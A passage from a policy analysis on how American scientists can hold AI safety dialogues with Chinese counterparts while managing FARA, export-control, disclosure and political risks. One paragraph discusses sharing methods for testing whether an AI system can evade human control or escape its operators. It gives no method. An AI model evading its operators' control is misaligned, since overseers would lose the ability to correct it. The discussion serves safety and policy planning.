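Meeting in a third country removes the risk of a Chinese exit ban and lets a Texas professor attend despite a travel ban that depends on the destination. It does little to reduce the risks from the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) or export controls, which can apply whether or not the meeting is in China. The Americans also lose the side meetings with officials and companies that Kelly and colleagues found so useful in Shanghai and Beijing.

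A multinational meeting can also look less like a private deal between Americans and Chinese. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a report connected with a scientific exchange on AI safety in May. Its steering committee included Max Tegmark and Xue Lan, who had both spoken on Senator Sanders's panel three weeks before the exchange. Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, were also members, as was someone from Singapore's technology regulator. All the contributors gave their views as individuals, not for their employers. However, a meeting of many countries is a poor place for two of them to argue frankly.

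### What to tell the government

In May 2024, around the time of the first official US–China talks on AI, American and Chinese participants met privately in Thailand to discuss military AI. The American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One participant, a former senior official, said that people like him could talk to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer".

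Telling officials about the talks in advance makes it harder to accuse participants of running their own foreign policy, which is the complaint behind the Logan Act. It can also help under FARA if officials ask, before the trip, to be debriefed afterwards, because the debriefing then wasn't the Chinese side's idea. An informal conversation leaves no record, so an e-mail with the dates, agenda and delegates would be more useful if questions arise two years later. Many professors don't have former colleagues at the Pentagon, so an organiser could write on behalf of the whole delegation.

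These precautions lose some trust on the Chinese side. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who said in July that official AI talks help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That argument may appeal to Congress, but Chinese scientists who hear it from a Track II participant may reasonably say less. Notifying officials also doesn't secure their approval or bind a congressional committee.

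### What to leave off the agenda

Choosing safer subjects reduces the danger of giving away sensitive technology. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two ways a dialogue could do harm. Participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build AI with offensive or military uses, which the brief calls proliferation. They might also reveal how capable American systems are when the government wants to keep that secret. They might do this by accident, or deliberately to build trust.

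For most subjects, Guest and Williams ask whether the discussion needs unpublished technical details or private information about what AI systems can do. Participants can discuss regulation, outside audits, red lines, international institutions and published safety research without either. Guest and Williams also suggest three technical subjects: how AI systems behave when they interact, how to stop them seeking power, and how to notice when one is acting strangely. Progress on these makes AI safer without making it much more useful. By contrast, training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful, so explaining how to do it well could help a rival build a better system.

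Sharing safety tests needs more care. Guest and Williams would share methods for testing whether an AI system can evade human control, but not methods for testing offensive abilities such as designing biological weapons. Testers often prompt a model or train it further until it shows the ability they are looking for, so teaching a rival to run a weapons test may also teach the rival how to get the weapon. It is harder to see how a rival could turn a model that escapes its own operators against the United States. But methods for testing whether a model can act on its own might help someone build a more capable one.

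Participants can also reveal information without describing any technology. For example, if an American mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the models are close to posing that danger.

The brief would have been useful to the Thailand group, which planned to take up generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next. Its members could safely discuss published research on how terrorists might misuse AI, but not the best questions for a weapons test. The group's exercises already used two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, which dealt with a weapon that had killed a pilot because of an algorithm's mistake. This setup lets officers discuss such a failure without describing a real weapon.

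Guest and Williams admit that these limits make the talks less informative, because companies' unpublished findings are often the most interesting. The limits are also hard to apply strictly. Karson Elmgren, who advised on the brief, spoke in China in spring 2026 about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Guest and Williams note that interpretability research seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. If Elmgren kept to published work, he probably revealed nothing new, but a strict organiser might still have cut that part of his talk.

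The brief is also not legal advice. Guest and Williams suggest sharing some unpublished findings about tests for evasion, but a company engineer would need to check whether export controls and the employer's rules allow it. A simpler rule for a mixed delegation is to discuss only what its members have published or are about to publish. This rule wouldn't stop spying, which Guest and Williams leave out of their analysis. The anonymous official told DefenseScoop he was sure that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The rule wouldn't stop political attacks either, since critics condemned the Sanders panel before anyone had spoken.

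### Lawyers and universities

A lawyer can check whether the Chinese partner is on a government list, and whether an agreement or joint statement commits the Americans to lobbying at home. A lawyer can also correct a scientist who assumes that FARA doesn't apply because safer AI benefits everyone. In October 2024 an American who wanted to advocate for a foreign environmental group argued that the work would benefit the whole world's population. The Justice Department refused to exempt the work from FARA, replying that it "would only incidentally serve domestic interests", Morrison Foerster reports.

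Legal advice costs money, and an inexperienced lawyer may advise against a lawful meeting. An organiser can reduce both problems by paying a specialist to write one memo for the whole delegation. Legal advice is private, so outsiders can't tell which AI dialogues get it.

University approval mainly protects a professor's job. If she tells her university who is paying, who is hosting and what she will discuss, it can't easily punish her later for hiding the trip. Professors at Florida's larger research universities need approval for work travel to China anyway. But asking gives a nervous administrator the chance to refuse, and approval doesn't bind the National Science Foundation or Congress. It is still worth asking if the professor is federally funded, because the university may otherwise find out about the trip from a joint statement.

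### Closed and open meetings

Two participants in the Thailand meeting spoke to DefenseScoop before they left, but asked it not to publish until the meeting was over, to "protect the process". Jack Shanahan, the retired general, let the reporter use his name, but the former senior official did not. The article does not name the organisers or whoever paid for the meeting.

The official also gave an example of why such groups want privacy. At an earlier session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the result would be "one dead American". He may have been joking. Because the session was private, the Americans could argue with him and continue the talks, but if a newspaper had named him, the series might have ended.

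A congressional investigator could still see the request to hold the story as concealment. That would be unfair, because the participants asked for a delay and promised to say more once they had left Asia. A delay protects the conversation and still lets the public learn that it happened. Withholding the funder's name is harder to justify, because it does little to help participants speak candidly.

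Kelly and colleagues were much more open about their trip in spring 2026. They published an account under their own names 15 days after leaving Beijing, just before the presidents met there, and described what each of them had argued. They wrote that common cause with China on AI risks "is not a concession", and pointed out that Senator Steve Daines was due to lead a bipartisan delegation to the same two cities. The account is best read as advocacy, and it doesn't identify the people they met privately. But it gives them a public record to cite if anyone calls the trip secret or disloyal.

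Claiming to have "made the American case" wouldn't suit a scientist who wants both countries to slow down, and it may leave Chinese counterparts unsure whether they are talking to independent experts or unofficial envoys.

Joint statements and lists of names carry a similar trade-off. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the scientists who signed each statement. Andrew Yao, for example, signed those from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Publishing names makes it hard to allege a secret deal, but it also gives critics names to attack. In the McCarthy era, prosecutors charged the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois under FARA over an anti-nuclear petition he had allegedly circulated at a French group's request, but a judge acquitted him. Signatories to a statement on AI can lower this risk by speaking only for themselves and promising no lobbying. Recording disagreements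 in the statement would also make it harder to blame every signatory for every line.

A dialogue can publish some of its material and still keep private who said what. For a July meeting of another of its dialogues, the Forum for Cooperation on AI, Brookings published a briefing paper, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). It held the meeting itself under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

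US–China organisers could go further and publish the funders, partners, agenda and names of willing delegates while keeping individual remarks private, which is probably the best compromise. Moolenaar mostly asked the Heartland China Association about money, partners, participants and contacts with officials, and an organiser can disclose most of that without exposing a Chinese scientist who criticised Beijing. Participants with the most to lose, such as Chinese-born scientists, should be free to keep their names off the list.

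### Changing the rules

The most detailed reform proposals concern FARA's academic exemption, which the Justice Department does not apply to political work. An American Bar Association task force (2021) found that the department interpreted the exemption so narrowly that it could discourage legitimate scholarship. In 2019 the department refused the exemption to a firm organising a conference of religious leaders on social problems, because a foreign ministry was paying and the subjects might also serve that government's interests. In 2020 it accepted that the exemption covered seminars on a foreign country's art and literature.

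The task force asked for detailed written guidance that would focus on influence operations a foreign government directs or controls, and treat foreign money as only one factor. That would help a scientist who runs a technical workshop, but it would be less help with a statement on red lines for AI, which is political on almost any reading.

Two of the task force's other proposals would do more for dialogues. The task force wanted Congress to delete the word "request" from the definition of an agent, according to FARA.us' *Task Force on FARA Releases Report*, a summary on a site edited by the task force's co-chair. The professor would then probably not have to register just because her hosts asked her to brief senators and she agreed. The task force also wanted to limit foreign principals to governments, political parties and those acting for them. This second change would help less with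 China, because prosecutors could argue that a state university acts for the government. ICNL makes similar proposals.

Opponents worry that foreign governments would exploit looser rules. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the Justice Department that some foreign principals already use exemptions to avoid disclosure, according to FARA.us' *Comment Period for FARA Rulemaking Closes*. The concern is reasonable, since an influence operation can easily be presented as a seminar. Inside Political Law's *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (2025) describes a bipartisan proposal to tighten the law by removing two other exemptions for agents of certain countries.

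The Justice Department could issue guidance without waiting for Congress, as it did in 2020 on the meaning of "agency". In August 2026 it said it was considering a final version of its new FARA regulations, but it gave no date. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) quotes the department's plan to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms use, but the quoted passages do not mention academics.

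The Justice Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation could extend guidance beyond FARA by jointly publishing worked examples of a paid trip, a joint statement and a technical session. This proposal is inferred from the problems scientists describe and is not part of the task force's plan. Officials might object that examples would show bad actors how to stay just inside the rules, and a later administration could withdraw them. But the examples would give cautious university lawyers something to rely on.

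A safe harbour would offer more protection. An organiser would notify the government of the funders, partners, delegates and agenda before a dialogue, and participants would not face FARA penalties for ordinary discussion as long as the notice was accurate. This too is an inference, and it goes beyond what the bar association and ICNL ask for. Organisers can already request an advisory opinion, but the answer can take months. The American group with the co-hosted conference wrote in May 2024, sent three more letters and got its answer in October. The Department of Justice took 30 days to answer a journalist's simpler question about attending a conference abroad.

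A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk considerably but the political risk less, because a member of Congress who distrusts the dialogue could accuse the administration of approving it. People who already think the exemptions are too loose would probably oppose a safe harbour, and some Chinese scientists might stay away if their names went to the US government.

Regular briefings for Congress would address political attacks more directly, and organisers could start them without a new law. This is also an inference, though participants already brief congressional staff occasionally. After each round of talks, an organiser could tell both parties' staff on the relevant committees who attended, who paid and what the group discussed. Staff who had heard this from the organiser would be less likely to rely on a hostile article. The briefings have to be the Americans' own idea, because acting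 on a Chinese partner's request could create the FARA problem the briefings were meant to avoid. Staff might also leak what they heard.

Briefings won't persuade members of Congress who object to any private discussion of AI with China. They may persuade those who mainly want to know who is paying for the talks, but only if organisers invite both parties, because the committee chairs may change again in two years.
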